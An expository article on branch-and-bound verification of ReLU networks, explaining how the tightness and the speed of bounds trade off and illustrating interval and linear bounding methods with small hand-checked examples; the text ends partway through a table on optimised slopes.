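# Tight or fast bounds in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

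## Verification by splitting into subproblems

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, or of finding an input in that region on which it fails. Testing can find a failure but cannot prove that none exists, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. A program that attempts this task is called a verifier, and it is *complete* if it always reaches a definite yes or no given enough time. Many complete verifiers, including the strongest, use branch and bound, a method from combinatorial optimisation. They divide the problem into subproblems, compute a lower bound on the network's output for each one, and keep dividing wherever the bound is too low to settle the question. The many methods for computing these bounds range from slow and accurate to fast and rough, and how much speed to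 give up for accuracy is one of the main decisions in designing such a verifier.

In an early case, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks, with 300 hidden neurons each, take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and advise whether to turn. The team proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Another common property is local robustness, which means that no change to an image smaller than some fixed size alters the label that a classifier gives it.

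Verifiers now handle much larger networks, but they still run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools in that year's contest combined branch and bound with fast linear bounds on graphics processors (GPUs). The networks included one with 275 parameters and one with 138 million. To prepare one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers that had been trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It did not finish on 2,994 of the properties, about 5%. For one of the six networks, the figure was 14%.

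### The property as a minimum

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer computes only weighted sums. The region of interest is usually an *input box*, which gives each input its own lower and upper limit. For local robustness, the box contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε.

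Verifiers reduce the property to the standard claim that a network with one output, f, is never negative in the box. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this by adding layers to the network. For robustness, an extra final layer subtracts the score of a wrong label from the score of the right one, so f is negative exactly when the wrong label scores higher. An extra layer can express any other linear inequality on the outputs in the same way, and further layers can express "and" and "or".

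The property then holds if the minimum of f over the box is zero or more. Finding that minimum exactly is hard. Because f is not convex, gradient descent may stop at a point that is not the lowest, and Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. It is much easier to get a lower bound, a number that provably does not exceed f anywhere in the box. The bound usually comes from a *relaxation*, a simpler problem that allows everything the network can do and also some things it cannot.

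If the lower bound is positive, f is positive everywhere in the box and the proof is done. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because f may go below zero somewhere or the relaxation may have allowed a combination of neuron values that no input produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case a false alarm. False alarms become rarer as the bound gets *tighter*, meaning closer to the true minimum.

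### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons whose inputs are

a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2.

The output is

f = 2.5 − ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2).

The function f is smallest where the two ReLU outputs have the largest sum. If a1 and a2 are both non-negative, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum equals that value, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the sum is 0. The minimum of f is therefore 0.5, reached along the whole edge x1 = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

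Each ReLU in this network can reach 2, the first at x1 = x2 = 1 and the second at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, but they cannot both do so at once. A relaxation that does not account for their shared inputs will therefore overestimate the sum of their outputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pair of sums to illustrate a different weakness, the information that fast bounds lose after a split.

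### Intermediate bounds

Before a verifier can relax a hidden ReLU, it needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the ReLU's input z that hold for every point in the region under consideration. Bunel and colleagues call these limits *intermediate bounds*. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons.

If a ReLU's input limits satisfy l ≥ 0, its output equals its input. If u ≤ 0, its output is always 0. In both cases the ReLU is *stable*, meaning that a linear function can replace it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*, and no linear function can replace it exactly because the bend in its graph lies inside the input range.

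For an unstable ReLU, the relaxation replaces the graph with a convex region around it, whose size depends on the intermediate bounds l and u. Without these bounds, the ReLU's output has no linear upper bound, because a line that stays above the ReLU for every large positive z needs a slope of at least 1, while one that stays above it for every large negative z needs a slope of at most 0. With them, the best linear upper bound is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, this line has height −l·u/(u − l), and the area between the line and the ReLU is −l·u/2. For l = −2 and u = 2, the height is 1 and the area is 2. If the verifier had found only the looser bounds −4 and 4, the height would be 2 and the area 8. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the term relaxation error for the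 area that the linear bounds leave around the ReLU. Loose bounds can also make a stable ReLU look unstable, so that the verifier relaxes a neuron it could have treated exactly.

Finding each of these limits is itself a bounding problem. To find l for a neuron, the verifier treats the neuron as the output of a smaller network, made of the layers before it, and computes a lower bound on that output. To find u, it does the same with the sign reversed. The verifier works layer by layer, because the relaxation of one layer feeds into the limits for the next, and it computes two bounds for every hidden neuron but only one for f. The choice between tight and fast bounds therefore arises twice within a single subproblem, once for the hidden neurons and once for f. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, warn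 that bounding the hidden neurons can easily become the slowest part of the computation. They write that the usual compromise is to use a fast method for these intermediate bounds and keep the slower one for f.

### Splitting an unstable ReLU

When the lower bound is negative, the verifier can remove some of the relaxation error by splitting. It chooses an unstable ReLU with input z and creates two subproblems. The first adds the condition z ≥ 0, so the ReLU copies its input, and the second adds z < 0, so the ReLU outputs 0. The chosen ReLU is therefore linear in each subproblem. Every point of the box belongs to one of the two, so if f is never negative in either, it is never negative in the original problem.

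A verifier can also split the input box in half. Bunel and colleagues found this very effective for small networks with few inputs but inadequate for larger convolutional networks, which have many inputs and whose unstable ReLUs offer far more places to split. The verifiers compared here mostly split ReLUs.

Repeated splitting produces a binary tree whose root is the original problem, and each node below the root adds one condition to those of its parent. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that after some splits, tighter intermediate bounds may show that other ReLUs have become stable, so the verifier never needs to split them. The method is complete because once a subproblem has no unstable ReLUs left, the network is a single linear function on it, and a linear program can either find the exact minimum or show that the conditions contradict one another.

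Splitting can also make the method very slow. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of conditions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the number of combinations can have 91 digits. A verifier is usable only because good bounds let it stop splitting long before it reaches the bottom of the tree.

### The loop: pick, split, bound, close

The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it keeps a list of open subproblems, initially just the root. It repeatedly takes one from the list, splits it on an unstable ReLU, and computes a lower bound for each of the two children. A child with a positive bound is *closed*, and any other child goes onto the list. When the list is empty, the property holds.

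The example runs the loop with a very crude relaxation, which Bunel and colleagues describe as part of Reluplex. The relaxation's only upper limit on the output of an unstable ReLU is u. Both ReLUs enter f with a minus sign, so the worst case sets each unstable one to its upper limit of 2, regardless of the inputs. The verifier uses the exact function for any ReLU that has become linear.

| Subproblem | f | Lower bound | Next step |
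|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 2.5 − ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2) | 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 | split on a1 |
| a1 < 0 | 2.5 − ReLU(a2) | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | close |
| a1 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − a1 − ReLU(a2) | 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 | split on a2 |
| a1 ≥ 0, a2 < 0 | 2.5 − a1 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | close |
| a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − a1 − a2 = 2.5 − 2·x1 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | close |

Five bounds prove the property. The first split proved it on one side but left the bound on the other at −1.5, because a2 can still be anything from −2 to 2 when a1 ≥ 0, so the relaxation of its ReLU is as loose as before. A child's bound never has to be worse than its parent's, since a bound that holds over a region also holds over any part of it, but it may not be better. x2 cancels only in the last row, where both ReLUs are linear, and the bound then accounts for the conflict between the two neurons.

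The loop can also end by finding a counterexample. Running the network on any input in the box gives an upper bound on the minimum, and verifiers use the relaxation to pick inputs likely to violate the property. If f is negative on one of them, that input is a real counterexample and the search stops. Zhang and colleagues give an example on a small network of their own. The root's bound of −2.1 is a false alarm, and so are the bounds of its two children. Of the four subproblems below those, two close with a bound of 0.4, one is another false alarm at −0.3, and the last, at −1.4, yields an input that violates the property. Their method first visits the child that seems more likely to contain a counterexample, and so finds one with two fewer visits.

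The order in which the verifier picks subproblems matters a lot when the property is false. In tests on 690 problems, Zhang and colleagues measured speedups of up to 80 times from a better order, and their method did particularly well on violated properties. When the property is true, the order hardly matters because the verifier has to close every branch. The running time then depends on the number of subproblems and how long each one takes. The number of subproblems depends on which ReLUs the verifier splits and how tight its bounds are, while the time per subproblem depends mostly on how the verifier computes the bounds.

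The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, give some idea of what splitting adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, bounds the whole problem with two linear methods, and stops without splitting if the bound is negative. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 properties in the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting does not account for the whole gap, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU and α,β-CROWN has other refinements. The 544 properties needed no splitting because a decent bound on the whole problem was enough to prove them.

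When a problem has to be split, the time each bound takes to compute matters as much as its quality. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared verifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the easy problems for the paper's base network, an older verifier that solved a linear program for every subproblem took 522.5 seconds and 585 branches on average. The paper's own verifier used the same basic rule for choosing splits, but computed faster linear bounds in batches on a GPU. It needed 2,589 branches, more than four times as many, but finished in 11.9 seconds. It took less than 5 milliseconds per branch, compared with roughly 0.9 seconds for the older verifier. A larger tree can therefore take less time to search, although the hardware accounts for part of the difference here, so the figures do not isolate the effect of tightness.

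The same choice arises in the small example. At the root, the crude relaxation gives a bound of −1.5, while the true value is 0.5. A method that gave a positive bound there would need one bound instead of five, and would be worth using if computing it took less time than computing all five faster ones. On a real network, we have to choose between spending time on a tighter bound for a subproblem and splitting it and bounding the two children quickly, without knowing how large the tree below it will be or whether a slower method would get the bound above zero.

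## When a tighter bound repays its cost

The time a verifier takes to prove a property is the number of subproblems it bounds multiplied by the average time it spends on each. A tighter method reduces the first number and increases the second. Suppose a fast method needs N_fast subproblems at t_fast seconds each, and a tight one needs N_tight at t_tight seconds each. The tight method finishes sooner if

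N_fast / N_tight > t_tight / t_fast,

that is, if it shrinks the tree by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each subproblem. For the older, tighter verifier in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Xu and colleagues, the left side was about 4.4 and the right side about 190. The two times have to cover all the work on a subproblem, and any fixed cost that both methods share brings their ratio closer to 1.

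An average time per subproblem is enough when the verifier uses one method throughout, but when it tightens only some subproblems, the time for each has to be counted separately. Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan (2021), in *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut*, do this for integer programming, where some variables must take whole-number values. Solvers for these problems also use branch and bound, and they tighten the relaxation by adding inequalities called cuts. A cut applies to every node below it and slows each one down. Han and Kazachkov (2026), in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, compare two trees that prove the same bound, where a node takes 1 unit of time before a cut and 1.3 after it. Cutting at the root gives a tree of 10 nodes, nine of which take 1.3 units, for a total of 12.7. Cutting further down gives a larger tree of 11 nodes,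 but it is faster, with a total of 12.2, because only four nodes take 1.3 units.

### The break-even factor

To apply the condition before the search is over, a verifier has to estimate both tree sizes. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, give a simple way to do it. Let the lower bound be l, a negative number, and suppose that every split raises it by i in both children. After k splits the bound is l + k·i, which reaches zero when k = −l/i. If no branch closes before that, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k nodes, which adds up to

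2^(−l/i + 1) − 1.

A tighter method that lifts every bound by d starts from l + d instead of l, so its tree has 2^(−(l + d)/i + 1) − 1 nodes. In a large tree the "− 1" hardly matters, and dividing one size by the other leaves

N_fast / N_tight ≈ 2^(d/i).

The tighter method reduces total running time if it takes less than 2^(d/i) times as long per subproblem. Raising the bound by i replaces one split on every path, which removes the bottom layer of the tree and so about half the nodes.

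With l = −1 and i = 0.1, the fast method needs 10 layers of splits and 2,047 nodes. A lift of d = 0.3 cuts this to 7 layers and 255 nodes, so the tighter method is worth using even if it takes up to eight times as long per node. The same lift is worth less when each split raises the bound by more. If each split raises it by 0.3, the lift replaces only one split, and the factor falls to about two. In general, a method that takes c times as long per node must lift the bound by at least i·log2(c) to be worth using. It has to match the gain from one split if it takes twice as long, between six and seven splits if it takes 100 times as long, and about ten if it takes 1,000 times as long.

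The starting bound l does not appear in the factor, although it decides how much time is at stake. It does matter in small trees. For i = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Starting bound | Nodes, fast method | Nodes, tight method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.3 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| −0.5 | 63 | 7 | 9 |
| −1 | 2,047 | 255 | 8 |
| −2 | 2,097,151 | 262,143 | 8 |

The formula also allows fractions of a layer, which real trees do not have. Kazachkov and colleagues point out that tightening shrinks a tree only when it removes a whole layer, so a slightly larger lift may remove many nodes when a small one removes none. With l = −1 and i = 0.3, the search needs four layers, or 31 nodes, because three layers leave the bound at −0.1. With a lift of 0.05, it still needs the fourth layer. A lift of 0.1 is just enough to remove that layer, which reduces the tree to 15 nodes.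 In a real search the effect is probably smoother, because different branches fall short by different amounts.

De Palma and colleagues use the estimate during the search to decide which subproblems should get the slower method. They measure d once, at the root, as the difference between the two methods' bounds, and take i from a moving average of the increases in the bound from parent to child. The result is less reliable the more real trees differ from the model.

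### When splits help one child more than the other

In the small network of the previous section, the first split raised one child's bound from −1.5 to 0.5 and left the other at −1.5. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, analysed trees in which every split raises the bound by p in one child and by q in the other. If G is the distance the bound still has to rise, the number of nodes t(G) satisfies

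t(G) = 1 + t(G − p) + t(G − q).

For large G, each extra unit of distance multiplies the size of the tree by a fixed factor φ, the number greater than 1 that satisfies φ^(−p) + φ^(−q) = 1. A lift of d therefore shrinks the tree by a factor of about φ^d. If p and q both equal i, this factor is 2^(d/i), as before.

The average gain is 8 and the lift is 24 throughout the table, so 2^(d/i) would always give a factor of 8. The ratios for unequal gains come from Le Bodic and Nemhauser.

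| Gains in the two children | φ | Factor for a lift of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 1.0905 | 8 |
| 6 and 10 | 1.0926 | 8.4 |
| 2 and 14 | 1.1204 | 15 |
| 1 and 15 | 1.1468 | 27 |

Mildly uneven gains make little difference, but very uneven ones make the tree much larger than the average suggests, because the paths that keep taking the smaller gain become very long. A lift is then worth more than the simple formula indicates. Very uneven gains also make the estimate rougher. Jiang (2026), in *Sharp Logarithmic Thresholds for Cut Schedules in an Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, proved that the number of leaves lies between φ^G and φ^(G + q), where q is the larger gain. The upper limit is twice the lower one for equal gains, but nearly eight times for gains of 1 and 15. If one child gained nothing at every split, the model's tree would never end. This doesn't happen in the small network because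 its second split raises both bounds by 2.

### Gains that shrink

In their paper on Lagrangian decomposition, De Palma and colleagues describe "diminishing returns" from splitting further down the tree, and conclude that at some depth time is better spent on tighter bounds.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the first split raises the bound by 0.2, the next by 0.18, the next by 0.16, and so on. Starting from −1, the bound passes zero after eight splits, which means a tree of 511 nodes. With a lift of 0.3, it needs only five splits and 63 nodes, so the tree is about eight times smaller. An estimate made at the root, with i = 0.2, would have given a factor of only 2.8. It is too low because the lift removes the last splits, which raise the bound least and produce the layers with the most nodes. A moving average of the gains corrects the estimate only gradually, as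 the search moves down the tree and the recorded gains fall.

Tightening has diminishing returns too. Kazachkov and colleagues added up to 100 rounds of cuts to each of 12 integer programs, and the bound generally rose by less each time. Their rough model has round k add a/k, where a is the gain from the first round. Suppose an iterative bounding method follows the same pattern, k iterations take k times as long as one, and each split raises the bound by i. The total lift is then roughly a·ln(k), so the tree shrinks by a factor of about k^(0.69·a/i). The tree shrinks faster than the time per subproblem grows only if a is more than about 1.44 times i. Otherwise, running more iterations on every subproblem takes more time than it saves. Even when a is large enough, the benefit is limited because the bound cannot rise above the optimum of the relaxation. De Palma and colleagues found that running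 their solvers for longer could close more subproblems and still take more time overall.

Kazachkov and colleagues proved that if every round of tightening gave the same gain, and the time per node grew no faster than a polynomial in the number of rounds, the fastest tree for a sufficiently hard problem would always include some tightening. Splitting alone makes the tree grow exponentially with the gap to be closed, which eventually outweighs the polynomial growth in time per node. They also showed that for any given problem, splitting alone is fastest if the time per node rises steeply enough with the number of rounds.

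### A lift that fades down the tree

Measuring d once, at the root, assumes that the tight method keeps the same advantage in every subproblem. The small network is a counterexample. Its crude relaxation used a flat upper limit of 2 for each unstable ReLU. The best linear upper bound, the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. At the root,

f ≥ 2.5 − (a1 + 2)/2 − (a2 + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5,

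which is a lift of 1 over the crude bound of −1.5. The crude method's first split gains 2 in one child and 0 in the other, or 1 on average, so the formula predicts that the sloping line will roughly halve the tree.

Both methods need five bounds, so the sloping relaxation saves no bound computations. For a1 < 0, both relaxations give 0.5. For a1 ≥ 0, the crude one gives −1.5 and the sloping one −0.5, so both methods have to split again, and both then get 0.5 in the last two subproblems. The two relaxations are the same once the ReLUs are linear, so the sloping line only gives an early improvement that the splits would have given anyway. Splits therefore raise the bound by less with the sloping relaxation. The second split raises it by 1, compared with 2 for the crude method. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same i for both trees.

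The gap d between the two bounds must also close at the bottom of any fully split branch if both methods take the split conditions into account, because no unstable ReLU remains for them to treat differently. When d shrinks during the search, 2^(d/i) overestimates the benefit of the tighter bound. However, some fast methods ignore part of the information from a split, and their bounds can fall further behind as the search goes deeper, which makes d grow.

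### Branches that close early

The formula also assumes that every path runs to full depth. In a worked example in *Learning to Split*, one side of a split contradicts the property's negation at once and needs no further work. In the extreme case, this happens at every split, so one child closes immediately while the other's bound rises by 0.1. Starting from a bound of −1, the search makes ten splits and visits 21 nodes. Lifting the bound by 0.3 reduces that to seven splits and 15 nodes. The node count falls by a factor of 1.4, rather than the 8 given by the formula, so a method that takes twice as long per node would be slower overall.

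In the earlier table, unequal gains made a lift more valuable because the average stayed fixed while the smaller gain fell. Here the smaller gain is fixed and the other child is closed. A moving average along the path to the current subproblem includes the gain of 0.1 but not the closed sibling's large gain, because the sibling is never on that path. The verifier therefore predicts a full tree when the actual tree is thin, and tends to switch to the slower method too readily.

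### Tighter bounds that change the splits

If two methods split the same ReLUs, the one with tighter bounds never needs a larger tree. But a verifier often uses its relaxation to choose the splits, so tightening the relaxation can change them. *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* (Shah, Dey and Molinaro, 2024) studies this effect in integer programming, where solvers normally split only on variables that have fractional values in the relaxation's solution. In one example, the looser relaxation leads to 11 nodes and the tighter one to 15, because tightening gives the most useful variable a whole-number value, so the solver can't split on it. In another family of problems, each built from n copies of a small problem, adding a single cut increases the tree from at most 4n + 1 nodes to at least 6·(2^⌊n/9⌋ − 1). For n = 90, the increase is from at most 361 nodes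 to at least 6,138.

These are worst cases. In experiments on random knapsack problems and standard benchmarks, Shah and colleagues found that small improvements in the bound had unpredictable effects and often enlarged the tree, while large ones usually shrank it. How often tighter bounds enlarge the tree in neural network verification is less clear. The splitting rule of Bunel and colleagues scores each ReLU from the network's weights and intermediate bounds, so tighter intermediate bounds can change which ReLU it splits. Tightening only the bound on f does not change those scores, so its effect is easier to predict.

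### Properties closed at the root, and violated properties

If the fast method proves the property at the root, both methods compute only one bound, and the tight method takes t_tight / t_fast times as long whatever its lift. If only the tight method succeeds at the root, any lift beyond −l saves no more work, which is why the factor is only 3 in the first row of the table of starting bounds, even though d/i is the same as in the other rows. The fast method can therefore do better overall on a benchmark with many easy properties, even when the tight method is clearly better on the hard ones.

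When a property is violated, the search stops at the first counterexample, so it doesn't build a complete tree. A subproblem that contains a counterexample can never close, because further splits only raise its bound towards a negative number, so −l/i no longer predicts anything. Tighter bounds can still close subproblems that contain no counterexample, and may lead to better inputs to try. But if a fast search would reach a counterexample after 10 subproblems, a method that takes eight times as long per subproblem must find one in the first subproblem to finish sooner. De Palma and colleagues tested their estimate only on properties that hold, so their timings don't show how well it works on violated ones.

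## Interval and linear bounds

The fastest bounding methods use the same matrix multiplications that run the network and don't need an optimisation solver. We can therefore measure their computation in *passes*, where one pass is the computation needed to run the network once on one input. Interval bounds take about two passes. A backward linear bound on f takes about one, but it needs intermediate bounds first, and computing those the same way can take thousands.

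### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a range for each neuron forward through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If μ lists the centres of one layer's outputs and r lists their radii, the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs have

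centres W·μ + b and radii |W|·r,

where W holds the weights, b the added constants, and |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so an input range from l to u becomes an output range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Each layer takes two multiplications instead of one, which is why the cost is about two passes. This includes the intermediate bounds of every hidden neuron.

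In the example network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so a1 and a2 have centre 0 and radius 2. The ReLU outputs range from 0 to 2, with centre 1 and radius 1. The output f has centre 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 and radius 2, so its range is −1.5 to 2.5. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is 2 below the true minimum of 0.5, because the rule treats the two neurons as independent, as if both could reach 2 at once.

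In a deep network, these errors multiply. The radius is a sum of absolute values, so opposite effects never cancel. Suppose two successive layers, each 100 neurons wide, have random weights of +1 and −1 and no ReLUs between them. Each input affects each output along 100 paths, whose weights mostly cancel, so their sum averages about 8 in absolute value. Interval bounds add up all 100 as if they had the same sign, so the output's range is about 12 times too wide.

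Gowal and colleagues tighten interval bounds by merging the property being verified into the network's last layer. Suppose the right label's score is 3h and the wrong label's is 2h, where h is a neuron's value between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately shows only that their difference is at least 0 − 2 = −2. Subtracting the scores first gives h, which is at least 0.

Training can also make interval bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to minimize a loss computed from their interval bounds, then compared these bounds with a complete solver given ten minutes per image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, interval bounds proved 91.8% of the test images robust at ε = 0.3, and the solver proved 92.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%. This training can greatly reduce accuracy. On a downscaled version of ImageNet,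 a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network trained this way misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

### Backward linear bounds

Backward linear bounds express f in terms of the inputs before taking any absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel. For the two random layers above, they would give the exact range. Three closely related versions appeared within about a year: Wong and Kolter's method (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*; CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*; and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), DeepPoly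 is one of the most widely used methods of its kind.

All three enclose an unstable ReLU, with input a between l and u, between two lines:

α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l).

The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. For negative a, α·a is at most 0, and for positive a it is at most a, so the line never rises above the ReLU's output. The triangle relaxation uses the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 together, but Singh and colleagues allow only one per neuron. With two lower lines per neuron, a sum of p ReLUs with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds.

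The verifier then works backwards from the output:

1. It writes f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. It replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. Either choice makes the term as small as it could be. Stable ReLUs become a or 0.
3. It writes each a as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is exact, and collects the terms.
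4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.

This procedure, called back-substitution, gives a linear function A·x + b that is never greater than f in the box. Its minimum has a simple formula, because each input can take its worst value separately: the lower limit if its coefficient is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. For a box with centre c and radii r, the minimum is

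A·c + b − (|A1|·r1 + |A2|·r2 + …).

The corner where this minimum occurs is also a candidate counterexample, and finding it takes no extra computation. For other input regions, only the last term changes. For a ball of radius ε, it becomes ε times the Euclidean length of A. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still combines back-substitution with a closed formula in this way, for networks that encode data for transmission.

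In the example network, both ReLUs have weight −1 in f, so the verifier uses both upper lines and gets the sloping-line bound from the previous section, 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5. The improvement over the interval bound comes entirely from the final substitution to the inputs, where x2 cancels. If the verifier stopped at a1 and a2 and set both to their upper limit of 2, it would get −1.5 again. Singh and colleagues use the same two neurons in their own example, where the true maximum of the sum of the ReLU outputs is 2, intervals give an upper bound of 4, and back-substitution gives 3.

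After a split, the verifier repeats the calculation with the split neuron's new limits.

| Subproblem | Interval bound | Linear function below f | Backward linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −1.5 | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| a1 < 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
| a1 ≥ 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| a1 ≥ 0, a2 < 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

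Backward linear bounds prove the property with five subproblems. Interval bounds cannot prove it on the last one. Both ReLUs are linear there, so no ReLU is left to split, but interval bounds still allow a1 and a2 to reach 2 at the same time. The crude relaxation used earlier did prove the property on this subproblem, because it used the exact function for stable ReLUs instead of passing on only their ranges.

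A verifier that uses interval bounds can still prove the property by splitting the input box. If it cuts the range of x2 into strips of width w, the upper limits of a1 and a2 add up to 2 + w in each strip, so the bound is 0.5 − w. Halving the range three times gives eight strips of width 0.25, each with a bound of 0.25, which proves the property. The verifier computes 15 bounds in total, compared with five when it uses backward linear bounds.

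The linear bounds in the table are minima over the whole input box, including points that violate the split conditions. This doesn't weaken the bounds here, but in general it does, so later methods add split multipliers.

### Choosing the lower line

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Each ReLU has the same slope whatever the sign of its weight, so one set of coefficients gives both a lower and an upper bound, which differ only in their constants.

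CROWN and DeepPoly instead choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

(α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2.

When a ReLU's input x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the line αx is a lower bound on its output for any slope α between 0 and 1. The area between this line and the ReLU changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l and at α = 0 if u is less. For l = −1 and u = 3, Wong and Kolter's slope of u/(u − l) = 0.75 leaves an area of 1.5, while a slope of 1 leaves 0.5.

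*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) treats CROWN and DeepPoly as equivalent, but their original rules differ when u = −l. CROWN then takes α = 1 and DeepPoly takes α = 0. Both hidden neurons of the example network are tied in this way. It doesn't affect f, because f uses only the upper lines, but it would matter for an output of ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2), whose true minimum is −2. With α = 0, the bound is

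−(a2 + 2)/2 = −1 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ −2,

which is exact. With α = 1, it is

a1 − (a2 + 2)/2 = −1 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 ≥ −3.

The two lower lines leave equal areas, but one gives a much better bound because the bound also depends on the rest of the network. Interval bounds also give −2 here, so a backward linear bound can be looser than an interval bound. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) avoids the choice of line by analysing two fixed versions, DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1, each of which uses the same lower slope for every unstable ReLU.

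In practice, the area rule usually helps. Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same slope as Wong and Kolter. With perturbations limited pixel by pixel, the largest perturbation for which CROWN could prove robustness was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, both with 1,024 neurons per layer. On one thread of a 2.0 GHz server processor, CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 1.5 on the first network, and 16.7 instead of 9.0 on the second. One would expect roughly this much extra time from computing separate coefficients for lower and upper bounds.

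Backward linear bounds also depend heavily on how the network was trained. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, Wong and Kolter's method proved no test images robust at ε = 0.1, although a strong attack failed on about 18% of them. On the same kind of network trained to have good bounds, the method proved 94.2% of the images robust, close to the 95.9% on which the attack failed.

### Optimised slopes

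Because any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the values that give the tightest one. Xu and colleagues do this with projected gradient steps, in a method now known as α-CROWN. Each step computes the bound and its gradient with respect to each α, moves every α in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint. The verifier can stop after any step and still have a valid bound.

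A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows how this works. Let

f = ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.4.

The second ReLU is stable, since x + 1 is never negative, so f = ReLU(x) − 0.3·x + 0.1. Its minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. The unstable ReLU has a positive weight, so the verifier uses its lower line:

f ≥ (α − 0.3)·x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1 − |α − 0.3|.

None of the fixed rules proves the property. CROWN's α = 1 gives a bound of −0.6, Wong and Kolter's α = 0.5 gives −0.1, and DeepPoly's α = 0 gives −0.2. We can instead adjust α, starting from α = 1 and taking steps of size 0.25. The minimum is at x = −1, where a small increase in α lowers the bound by the same amount, so each step reduces α.

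| Step | α | Worst input | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
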